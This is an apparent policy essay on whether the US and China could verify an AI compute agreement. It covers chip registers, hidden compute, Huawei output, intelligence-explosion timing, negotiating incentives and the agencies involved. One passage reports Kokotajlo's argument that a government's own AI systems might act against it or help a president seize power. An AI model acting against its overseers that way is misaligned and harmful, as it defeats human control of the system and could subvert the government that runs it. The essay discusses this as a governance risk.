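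A register of new chips could cover most of the world's compute within a few years. If the world's stock of compute keeps growing 2.6 times a year, the chips that exist today will make up 38 percent of the total after one year, 15 percent after two and 6 percent after three. So if every factory began recording its chips today, governments would have records for 94 percent of the world's compute within three years, even if they never found any older chips. If recording began a year later, governments would reach 94 percent a year later, and the unrecorded chips would have 2.6 times as much compute.

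### What the same error rate hides

Suppose inspectors always miss 1.5 percent of the world's compute, and one secret project has everything they miss. The table shows the results for two invented world totals, in H100-equivalents. Training times are for chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed. Research speeds are based on Kokotajlo's guess that ten times more compute makes research about three times faster.

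| | World stock of 20 million | World stock of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden compute | 300,000 | 1.5 million |
| Time to train a model with 10²⁷ operations | 48 days | 10 days |
| Hidden share | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Research speed, compared with one project that had all the declared compute | 12% | 12% |

The stock may soon reach the larger total. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to an earlier AI Futures Project scenario, projected that the stock would grow 2.25 times a year, from 10 million to 100 million in about three years. Actual growth has been faster. At 2.6 times a year, the stock would go from 20 million to 100 million in about 20 months.

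Whether the extra 1.2 million hidden H100-equivalents matter depends on which danger we are worried about. If a model becomes able to design a new pathogen after a certain amount of training, the absolute amount of hidden compute matters. But if the fear is that a secret project will overtake the rest of the world, its share of compute matters more. A project with 1.5 percent of the world's compute would be just as far behind whether the total is larger or smaller.

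The absolute amount of hidden compute would matter more under a cap on AI, because legal developers would stop at the cap and a small secret project could pass them. Without a cap, they would keep advancing and stay ahead of it. The growing stock of compute therefore does little harm to Marsh's first step, which has no cap, but it could badly weaken a later deal that had one. Inspectors would have to find 99.7 percent of the total to keep hidden compute down to 300,000 out of 100 million.

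### Chips made in China

Huawei made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, according to Epoch AI's median estimates. The 2026 chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. But they provide more compute than smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, also by Epoch AI's median estimate, and would fill almost 11 sites the size of Horinger.

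For verification, the origin of the parts matters more than the number of chips. American investigators can estimate a Chinese company's output from its purchases of foreign parts, but not once it switches to Chinese parts. Huawei's leading chip in 2025 used logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 about 510,000 of Huawei's chips will use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and the other 990,000 will probably use Chinese memory. It expects the stockpile to run out this year. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is making a growing share of the logic dies. Marsh is therefore right that investigators are losing a useful source of evidence, but most of it is already gone.

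Without that evidence, the estimates are imprecise. Most figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have a 90 percent range that extends by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. If that holds for Huawei's 2026 output, the true figure could be anywhere from about 590,000 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents. The difference is enough to fill nine sites the size of Horinger. The database also covers only five chip designers, and Huawei is the only Chinese one.

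The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has been working to increase its most advanced production fivefold within two years, and Huawei is adding two factories whose ownership is unclear, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. But Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI thinks the company's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it relied only on Chinese supplies.

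American chip exports would have a mixed effect on verification. Chips that China buys legally from Nvidia leave a seller's record, whereas chips from SMIC don't. According to a Council on Foreign Relations article in favor of keeping export controls, three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If Washington allowed such sales, it could trace a larger fraction of China's chips, but China would have far more compute to hide.

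Weak chips limit the computing capacity of Chinese datacenters. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Horinger had 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI's list put Horinger at 81,000 H100-equivalents and Colossus 2 at 1,112,000. Another Epoch AI figure for Colossus 2, 1,475,000, seems to include a later expansion and would put Horinger at 5.5 percent. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* concludes from the November estimate that China is short of chips, not electricity.

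Inefficient chips also make a secret site harder to hide. Horinger, which uses Huawei chips, needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while Colossus 2 needs about 0.85. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would therefore need about 21 megawatts with Huawei's current chips but 8.5 with the chips at Colossus 2. Only the first figure is above the 10 megawatts at which an automatic classifier recognized every datacenter in its sample. This handicap may last a while, since Epoch AI expects Horinger to need 351 megawatts for 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, or about 2.5 kilowatts each.

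### Are chips spreading to more owners and countries?

So far, ownership has become more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 63 percent of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025. Google alone had about a quarter. Epoch AI also found that the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The world's total AI compute is growing more slowly, by a factor of 2.6 a year, and takes almost nine months to double.

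Chinese companies' stock of AI compute has grown a lot, but the rest of the world's has grown faster. The Chinese stock rose from about 244,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2024 to 1.16 million at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or computers abroad, according to Epoch AI estimates quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. Chinese companies' share of the world's compute fell to just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

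Using customs records, Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. An agreement between the two countries would therefore cover more than 80 percent of that compute.

The compute that Chinese companies rent abroad is the main exception. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports a study by the Washington think tank IFP, which estimates that China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips, and that about 1 million of the total are in foreign datacenters. IFP expects 2.8 million out of 8.8 million to be abroad by the end of 2027, which would raise the rented share from 22 to 32 percent. One foreign site, DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, was the fifth largest in the world by power on Epoch AI's list. Chinese and American inspectors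 would need Malaysia's permission to enter it. As the rented share grows, a deal between only the two governments would cover a smaller share of China's AI work each year.

Verification also depends on who uses the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI labs at Google and Meta) used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably runs other companies' models or recommends videos and advertisements. If inspectors watched only the leading developers, they would miss millions of chips that someone could put to other work. Waiting may help inspectors here too, because the leading developers' share may grow. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's compute. If they quadrupled it every year while the total tripled, they would have about 80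 percent within five years.

### Smaller sites and better algorithms

Developers can already train a model on chips spread across many places, but not a frontier model. The largest successful decentralized run reached about 0.1 percent of frontier scale and still used specialized AI chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The training compute of frontier models has grown by a factor of four to five each year, so that run used about as much compute as frontier models did four or five years ago.

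The gap is better evidence about ordinary computers than about what a determined government could do. Astral Codex Ten cites an estimate from Plan A that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the world's phones and computers, which nobody could organize in secret. A government that split 100,000 AI chips among 20 sites would find it much easier because it could connect the sites with fast private cables. Companies with datacenters like Colossus 2 have little reason to try this, so the 0.1 percent record doesn't show how far a government could get. The concern is reasonable, but there is no sign yet that it is becoming urgent.

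Better algorithms are a more serious problem. Epoch AI expects smaller, cheaper models to quickly match today's frontier. The MIRI researchers estimate that algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a project that would fill Colossus 2 today would need about 14,000 H100-equivalents in four years, barely more than the sensible first threshold for declaration, 10,000. By then, 300,000 hidden H100-equivalents would be as useful as 24 million are today, if the people running them kept up with the latest methods.

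An early chip count would not slow algorithmic progress, because researchers will go on improving algorithms whether or not inspectors visit datacenters. It would, however, reduce the number of hidden chips that could run the improved algorithms. Algorithmic progress is a better argument for early limits on research than for early inspections, but such limits are much harder to verify.

### What happens to all the chips if a deal fails?

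Even a perfectly verified agreement could leave the world in more danger if the two countries stopped improving software but kept building chips. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises this objection to Plan A. The plan would pause software progress in about 2030, just before an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve AI faster and faster. Meanwhile, compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. More compute would help developers build capable AI whose reasoning people can follow. But if the deal collapsed, somebody could resume work on software with the extra chips.

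The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase by 2033 would therefore make it 5² = 25 times faster than in 2030, and a ten-thousandfold increase by 2040 would make it 5⁴ = 625 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. Companies would also have to publish new algorithms even if nobody was allowed to use them, so a government that broke the deal could adopt all the forbidden algorithms at once.

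Plan A tries to prevent this by putting American datacenters in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that each country could destroy the other's if it cheated. Forethought doubts that a government would do it. Nuclear deterrence works if neither side attacks, but this threat works only if the victim of cheating is willing to attack and lose its own datacenters in return. The victim would also have to destroy the cheater's chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the economy. While a president spent a few days deciding, the cheater might copy its new models somewhere safe.

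Forethought leans toward the opposite plan, at least at first, which is to stop adding compute and let software improve slowly. Governments could build more chips later if they changed their minds, but they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had. Forethought isn't sure which plan is safer, though, because software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and AI that gets its ability from compute is probably easier to understand. The objection also matters less to someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, because a faster one could add little to that risk.

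The AI Futures Project estimates that each year in which compute grows 2.6 times would make an intelligence explosion almost twice as fast. Inspectors would then have about half as long to notice one. A register that governments update every 90 days would be useless for detecting an explosion that takes two weeks. A first agreement without limits wouldn't create this problem, and waiting wouldn't avoid it, because companies are building the chips anyway.

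Forethought's alternative also fits Marsh's first step better than Plan A does. Inspectors verifying a pause in chip building mostly need to watch factories and construction sites and count the chips, which they could start learning to do now. Verifying a pause in software requires knowing what the chips are computing.

### The case for waiting

Governments that wait may get better tools. Engineers are still testing the devices that would show what chips are doing, and an agreement signed before those tests finish might rely on equipment that doesn't work. Record-keeping is improving even without a deal. As part of a plan to sell certain chips to China, the Trump administration introduced rules in January 2026 that make chipmakers check their customers and their customers' customers, according to Astral Codex Ten.

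Negotiators who wait may also find more political support. Astral Codex Ten points out that nobody expects Plan A to pass immediately. Even in the scenario, politicians don't take it seriously until 2028 or 2029, when the danger has become too obvious to ignore. A frightening accident could persuade leaders to accept inspections that they would refuse today.

As long as most compute sits in a few hundred huge buildings, waiting a year or two won't make it impossible to find. A single count also goes out of date quickly. If inspectors counted every AI chip in the world this month and never updated the list, it would cover less than 40 percent of the world's compute by the end of 2027.

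Marsh expects a late deal to be harder to verify because it would follow years of chip production by two hostile countries, which would also be negotiating with more at stake and worse information. Timing is the biggest weakness in the plan to wait for a crisis. A crisis can create political will quickly, but training inspectors and testing equipment takes longer. Even on MIRI's optimistic estimate, a register of chips and their owners would take up to a year. If the crisis were the start of an intelligence explosion that took a year, the inspectors might not finish the register until it was no longer useful.

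### Planning early and signing early

Most of the slow work doesn't require China's agreement. Marsh suggests that the US government could start a chip registry by itself. It could probably use Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets it demand information from companies, to find the chips at home, and use its intelligence agencies to find those abroad. It could also pay to develop monitoring equipment and train the people who would install it. If negotiations with China never began, the United States would have spent some money but would still have learned where its own chips were.

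Construction schedules are a stronger reason than diplomacy to start this preparation soon. Operators build a datacenter on empty land in under two years, according to Epoch AI, while Harack and colleagues expect equipment for verifying what chips compute to be ready in about five. By then, companies will have built at least two more generations of datacenters. Marsh proposes requiring new datacenters to be ready for quick conversion to inference once a working verification system exists. Governments could go further and require builders to leave room for network taps before the final design is ready. Such a rule would soon have a large effect because, at current growth rates, more than 60 percent of the compute that will exist a year from now is in chips not yet delivered.

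The one clear advantage of signing early that planning can't replace is access to China's own chip production. Washington can no longer learn much about this production from foreign sales records, and each year's output adds to the number of chips whose location it can only guess. Visits to a few finished datacenters wouldn't solve this, because Huawei could send its newest chips elsewhere. If Beijing would accept only one kind of inspection soon, a running count of AI chips leaving SMIC's factories would probably be more useful than a tour of the Horinger datacenters.

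## Would Washington and Beijing accept it?

Neither government has publicly offered to let the other inspect a chip factory or a datacenter. Since 2024 they have agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other about incidents and, by one official's account, to keep humans involved in military decisions. These agreements don't include inspections, chip counts or lists of datacenters.

### What they have agreed so far

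Officials from the two countries first met to discuss AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American controls on AI chips, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The meeting produced no joint statement or plans for joint work. That November in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, point out that neither country made its policy depend on the other's. The two sides negotiated only when and how to announce their shared position.

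The talks lapsed after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025 and came up again when he visited Beijing in May 2026. On May 19, China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. Geopolitechs noted that Washington still hadn't formally announced the dialogue by then, two days after the White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit. The official statements don't support reports by some news aggregators that the presidents signed an AI safety pact in Beijing. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, but that it was hard to add them while the two countries were competing.

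The dialogue began in September as part of trade negotiations. It took place during the eighth round, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, which resulted in a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House also announced both. It didn't define an incident, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), so the two governments apparently still have to agree on the threshold for reporting one.

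When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for more communication to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on minimum guardrails but did not say what they were. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for Washington, then told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to always keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement released after the meeting. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how the commitment Bessent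 described would work or how anyone would monitor it.

The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that the two sides had scheduled a round of the dialogue for November 27. No public account of the meeting seems to have appeared by December 5, so it is unclear whether it took place. The presidents may discuss AI again at the G20 summit in Miami later in December.

Scher and colleagues sketched six stages. The two governments have started on the second, which includes secure channels, but they haven't announced any research on verification, which is part of the first.

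### Washington's reasons

Washington's best reason to accept Marsh's proposal is probably that a chip count would reveal more about China than about the United States, and this reason doesn't depend on trusting Beijing.

Bessent has given other reasons for talking. He worries that terrorists or criminals will get hold of powerful models, and he said in a speech on November 10 that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two countries. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He has also argued that the United States can safely hold these talks because it is ahead.

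Some of the pressure comes from the AI industry. In July, leading figures at the major developers requested pacing tools, which would have to include ways to check that rivals were slowing down too. On November 22 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humanity could lose control of superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, responded by calling for Congress to pause advanced AI development, VOA reported. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, so they will have a large say in any law that lets foreign inspectors into private datacenters.

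Trump is the main obstacle on the American side. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he opposed any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supports dialogue but has warned that it must not drift toward global governance. These objections apply less to counting chips than to capping them, and less to a bilateral deal than to a new international agency. Trump could in principle accept Marsh's first step, because it lets him keep building. He might still refuse if he expected it to create pressure for the second.

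The administration also distrusts Beijing. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists some of the disputes around the May visit. The State Department had sanctioned three Chinese firms for supplying satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces, and Kratsios had accused Chinese entities of stealing American AI on an industrial scale. UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關* reports that Bessent said after Shenzhen that staying ahead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, which hackers have reportedly used in cyberattacks. An official with these views will be suspicious of any inspection visit that might teach China something.

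Even if Trump agreed, Beijing might doubt that he could deliver. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, said in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Trump was less able to keep his promises after the elections. His successor could also drop the agreement, just as Trump's administration let the Geneva talks lapse.

### Beijing's reasons

China has far fewer AI chips than the United States, so it has more to fear from a race that depends on compute. Beijing might accept inspections in order to get a later agreement that slowed the United States, which would reduce this disadvantage.

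Chinese leaders also say they take the risks seriously. Xi devoted one of the four parts of his speech at Shanghai's AI conference in July to safety, and called for monitoring, early warning and permanent human control (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). Like Washington, Beijing worries about terrorists and criminal gangs, as South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported in May. China also treats the dialogue as part of steadier relations with the United States.

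International inspectors already work in China. The IAEA inspects some civilian nuclear sites there, alongside Chinese nuclear agencies, and chemical weapons inspectors visit chemical plants. Beijing would find Marsh's inspections harder to accept. As a recognized nuclear-weapon state, China doesn't have to open its nuclear sites, and it decides which ones the IAEA may choose from. Both groups of inspectors also work for international organizations, while Marsh's agreement would probably send US government employees. Still, Chinese officials know how to prepare a site for foreign inspectors, escort them and argue about what they may see.

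Beijing would also need local officials to cooperate. During an anti-pollution campaign in the 2010s, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled air monitors to protect their industries. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspection teams. A province that had attracted a large datacenter might be just as protective of it.

The main Chinese objection is that the United States would write the rules. Bessent has said he wants to build American best practices and values into AI and spread them around the world. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that China would not accept being placed in a system for assessing risks or checking compliance that the United States alone had defined, but supports exchanging incident reports and testing methods on equal terms. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson also repeated in September that Beijing wants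 the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The spokesperson treated talks with Washington as compatible with this aim, so a bilateral chip count need not conflict with it.

Other Chinese experts also favor narrow cooperation. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarizes several views from May 2026:

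- Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic. She suggests technical exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises and a way to communicate about incidents, partly because one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.
- Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, would extend the Lima statement to other nuclear powers and turn it into detailed rules. He thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic.
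- The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank, warns of losing control over AI and argues that only China and the United States can lead the world toward effective rules.

These experts don't speak for the government, and none of the proposals in the summary involves counting chips or visiting datacenters. Beijing's aims are harder to judge. Xiao wrote in September that it had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue, which left Washington to shape much of it. Chinese officials might reject datacenter visits, or might not have considered them yet.

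### Who wants a deal depends on who is ahead

Plan A assumes that China will want a deal because it would otherwise fall far behind. The LessWrong post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions this assumption. It puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and says it is unclear whether that lead will grow. China also leads in batteries, drones, electricity and industrial robots, so its leaders may not believe that a few months' lead in AI could decide everything. One of the scenario's authors agreed that this would weaken China's reasons for a deal, but replied that it would strengthen America's, because the side falling behind usually has more reason to want one.

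A simple model shows when both might agree. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to a country and losing it is worth nothing. The race also has a chance, r, of ending in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. If a country thinks its chance of winning is p, the race is worth 100 × p × (1 − r) to it. A deal avoids the catastrophe and is worth 100 in total, which the two countries can divide. They can find a division that suits both only if their values for the race add up to less than 100.

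| What the two countries believe | Chance of catastrophe | Race's value to the US | Race's value to China | Total | Could a deal suit both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both give the US an 80% chance of winning | 10% | 72 | 18 | 90 | Yes, if the US gets 72 to 82 |
| Both think the race is even | 10% | 45 | 45 | 90 | Yes, with an equal split |
| The US gives itself 80%, China gives itself 50% | 10% | 72 | 45 | 117 | No |
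| The US gives itself 80%, China gives itself 50% | 30% | 56 | 35 | 91 | Yes, if the US gets 56 to 65 |

The numbers are invented, and the model assumes that both sides would keep their promises. But it suggests that a lead doesn't by itself rule out a deal, although the leader will demand better terms. If the United States were far ahead, it would reject the equal split in the first row but might accept a cap that let it keep more compute than China.

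In the third row, a deal fails because both countries are optimistic. This could realistically happen, since each can choose a measure that makes it look strong. Trump says the United States is ahead "by a lot", which is true of compute. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites a Stanford report in which the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one on a popular benchmark in March 2026. Mutual chip counts could settle part of this disagreement, but they would be less useful if the two governments mainly disagreed about whose researchers had better ideas.

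Fear of catastrophe also affects the country that is ahead in AI. Kokotajlo argued in the July interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that this makes AI different from nuclear weapons, which rarely threaten the country that owns them. A government's own AI systems might act against it or help a president seize power at home. If American leaders came to believe this, they might want limits even while the United States was still ahead.

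The lead can also change during negotiations. China would have less reason to accept limits if its chip factories caught up, and more if American controls held it back for years. Either government might delay because it expected to be in a better position later. Marsh's first step partly avoids this problem because it doesn't fix either country's share of anything. Two governments that disagree about who will win can still count each other's chips, provided neither thinks the count would help the other win.

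### Chip controls and copied models

Washington's most obvious bargaining tool is access to American chips. According to Fudan University, Reuters reported during Trump's May visit that the Commerce Department had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to around ten Chinese companies. Each could buy up to 75,000, or about 750,000 in all. The H200 has about the same peak speed as the H100, so these chips would fill nine sites the size of Horinger and provide almost two-thirds as much compute as Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or computers abroad.

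But China hasn't been eager to buy the approved chips. They have to pass through the United States for testing, and the US government takes a share of the revenue. According to the Fudan analysis, these conditions made China worry about tampering and hidden backdoors. In November Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own supply. Offering more H200s might therefore gain Washington little. And if fear of tampering makes Beijing hesitate to accept Nvidia chips that have passed through the United States, it will probably be even warier of American monitoring devices such as network taps.

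New restrictions can also harm the talks. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in datacenters abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Trump had delayed tougher limits, and quotes him saying he didn't want to insult China just before arriving. Xiao has asked both governments to avoid new sanctions and technology restrictions right before a dialogue.

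The dispute over distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is harder to contain. After the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, whose abilities surprised Silicon Valley, American officials and commentators argued about whether Chinese firms had copied from American models. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, and China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of double standards, as Xiao recounts. An administration that believes Chinese labs are already copying American models will be reluctant to send Beijing detailed progress reports. The accusation weakens the case for counting chips much less, because counting chips doesn't give inspectors the model outputs they would need for distillation.

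Washington could offer China chips in exchange for inspections. Sheehan opposes using the dialogue to trade looser chip controls for more safety, because making AI safe takes sustained effort and he doesn't think a government will make that effort as a half-hearted concession. MacCarthy and Schonander would also keep chip controls out of the talks. Sheehan's argument is persuasive for safety research but weaker for a chip count, because inspectors would count the same number of chips whether China is sincere or admitted them only to get chips. The larger risk is that China would take the chips and then stop the inspections.

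The negotiators also couldn't keep the two subjects completely apart, because serial numbers could expose smuggling routes. They would have to decide whether American export officials could use a Chinese register. They could agree that inspectors may use the numbers only to check the register, but then American officials who want to stop smuggling would have to give up valuable evidence.

### Alternatives to a negotiated agreement

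Sheehan thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably impossible at present. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own AI safer because that protects its own people, whatever the other does. American and Chinese experts would meet to exchange testing methods and warnings about new threats, and the United States could learn from China's experience with registering and testing models. Sheehan would treat any binding agreement as a bonus. He admits this approach may not be enough if AI becomes more dangerous.

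MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, build on the same idea. They want technical experts to meet regularly about a short list of risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and serious errors in critical infrastructure. The two sides would not trade concessions. MacCarthy and Schonander reject a proposal by Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, for agreements that would constrain China's AI and, to a lesser extent, America's. Red lines might come later, after the two sides had built some trust.

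This is close to what the governments are doing now. Bessent wants to exchange testing practices, and the incident channel fits the suggestion that officials contact each other between meetings about urgent developments. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) proposes a slightly more demanding next topic, which is what developers must do before they release a system. An exchange like this takes little effort and could start at once. But it can't reveal a hidden datacenter or confirm a declared one, and a government could take part for years without preparing for inspections.

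Kokotajlo now favors a third approach, in which the United States first regulates its own companies and then invites China to match the rules. American companies might, for example, have to limit research and development to 20 percent of their compute and use the rest to serve customers. The government could also track chips and protect whistleblowers. He argues that this wouldn't simply hand China the lead, because Chinese progress largely depends on American progress. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy.

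American officials who complain about distillation unintentionally support Kokotajlo's premise. If Chinese labs rely heavily on American models, slowing American research would slow them too. Otherwise, the United States would lose more by acting alone, and China might catch up instead of adopting the same rules. Sheehan warns against assuming that the United States will stay ahead, because Chinese researchers have been very inventive with much less compute.

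| Approach | Does it need China's agreement? | Would it verify China's chips? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh's mutual inspections | Yes | Yes, at declared sites | Neither government has asked for them |
| National action in parallel | Only for the exchanges | No | Each side may do too little |
| Exchange without negotiation | Yes, but not to any limits | No | Talks may never lead to checks |
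| American rules first | Not at the start | Only if China later accepts inspections | China may not match the rules |

The American-rules-first approach fits best with Marsh's proposal. To enforce a limit on research compute, the United States would need a chip registry, trained auditors and legal access to private datacenters, and it would need nearly all of these for mutual inspections too. American officials could then show Chinese visitors a working system at New Carlisle, which might be more convincing than a draft. The other two approaches are also compatible with inspections but do less to prepare for them.

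Kokotajlo pictures even the full Plan A as regular contact between hundreds of officials on each side, rather than one big treaty. He compares it to the Second World War, when American and Soviet staffs coordinated constantly while the Soviets spied on the American atomic bomb project. Neither government currently has such a staff for AI.

### Who would run it?

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the two governments might fail to make an agreement work even if their leaders wanted one. It describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the powerful agencies don't know how to test frontier models and the people who do have no power to make decisions. The paper accepts that mistrust remains fundamental, but it also expects that, because these institutions are weak, a promise between presidents would produce little more than a channel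 for talks.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the most experience testing frontier models, but it isn't a regulator. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing its evaluations for a time. The Treasury runs the talks with China because they grew out of trade negotiations, but Bessent has only a small staff for AI. The Energy Department and its nuclear security agency have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since 2024. The State Department has arms control specialists.

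China divides the work in a similar way. The Cyberspace Administration registers AI services, the industry ministry sets technical standards, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans AI datacenters. The Foreign Ministry can negotiate but lacks the rank and technical staff to direct the others. China's closest counterpart to CAISI is a network of research institutes, several of which test models, though the network itself doesn't. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which would make its participation awkward.

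Accounts of the Geneva talks differ on what went wrong. MacCarthy and Schonander say the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion turned to politics and trade. Asia Society says both sides relied on generalists. On either account, neither delegation could have organized an inspection. An agreement on datacenters would need people who can negotiate access, people who know the machines, and someone senior enough to order a reluctant ministry or company to cooperate.

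Asia Society focuses mainly on testing models, which is harder to organize than counting chips. The Commerce Department already has export records for American chips, and the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency absorbed the agency that ran the INF inspections. The NDRC is a plausible Chinese partner because it helps plan datacenters. But no one has put any of these bodies in charge of AI inspections, and Asia Society expects the wider dialogue to take at least one or two years to produce a lasting structure.

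Xiao describes the same gap and suggests starting with named emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. Both governments need these anyway for the incident channel they agreed to in September. If the other side later sent these offices a list of large datacenters, their staff would at least know whom to call about a mistake.
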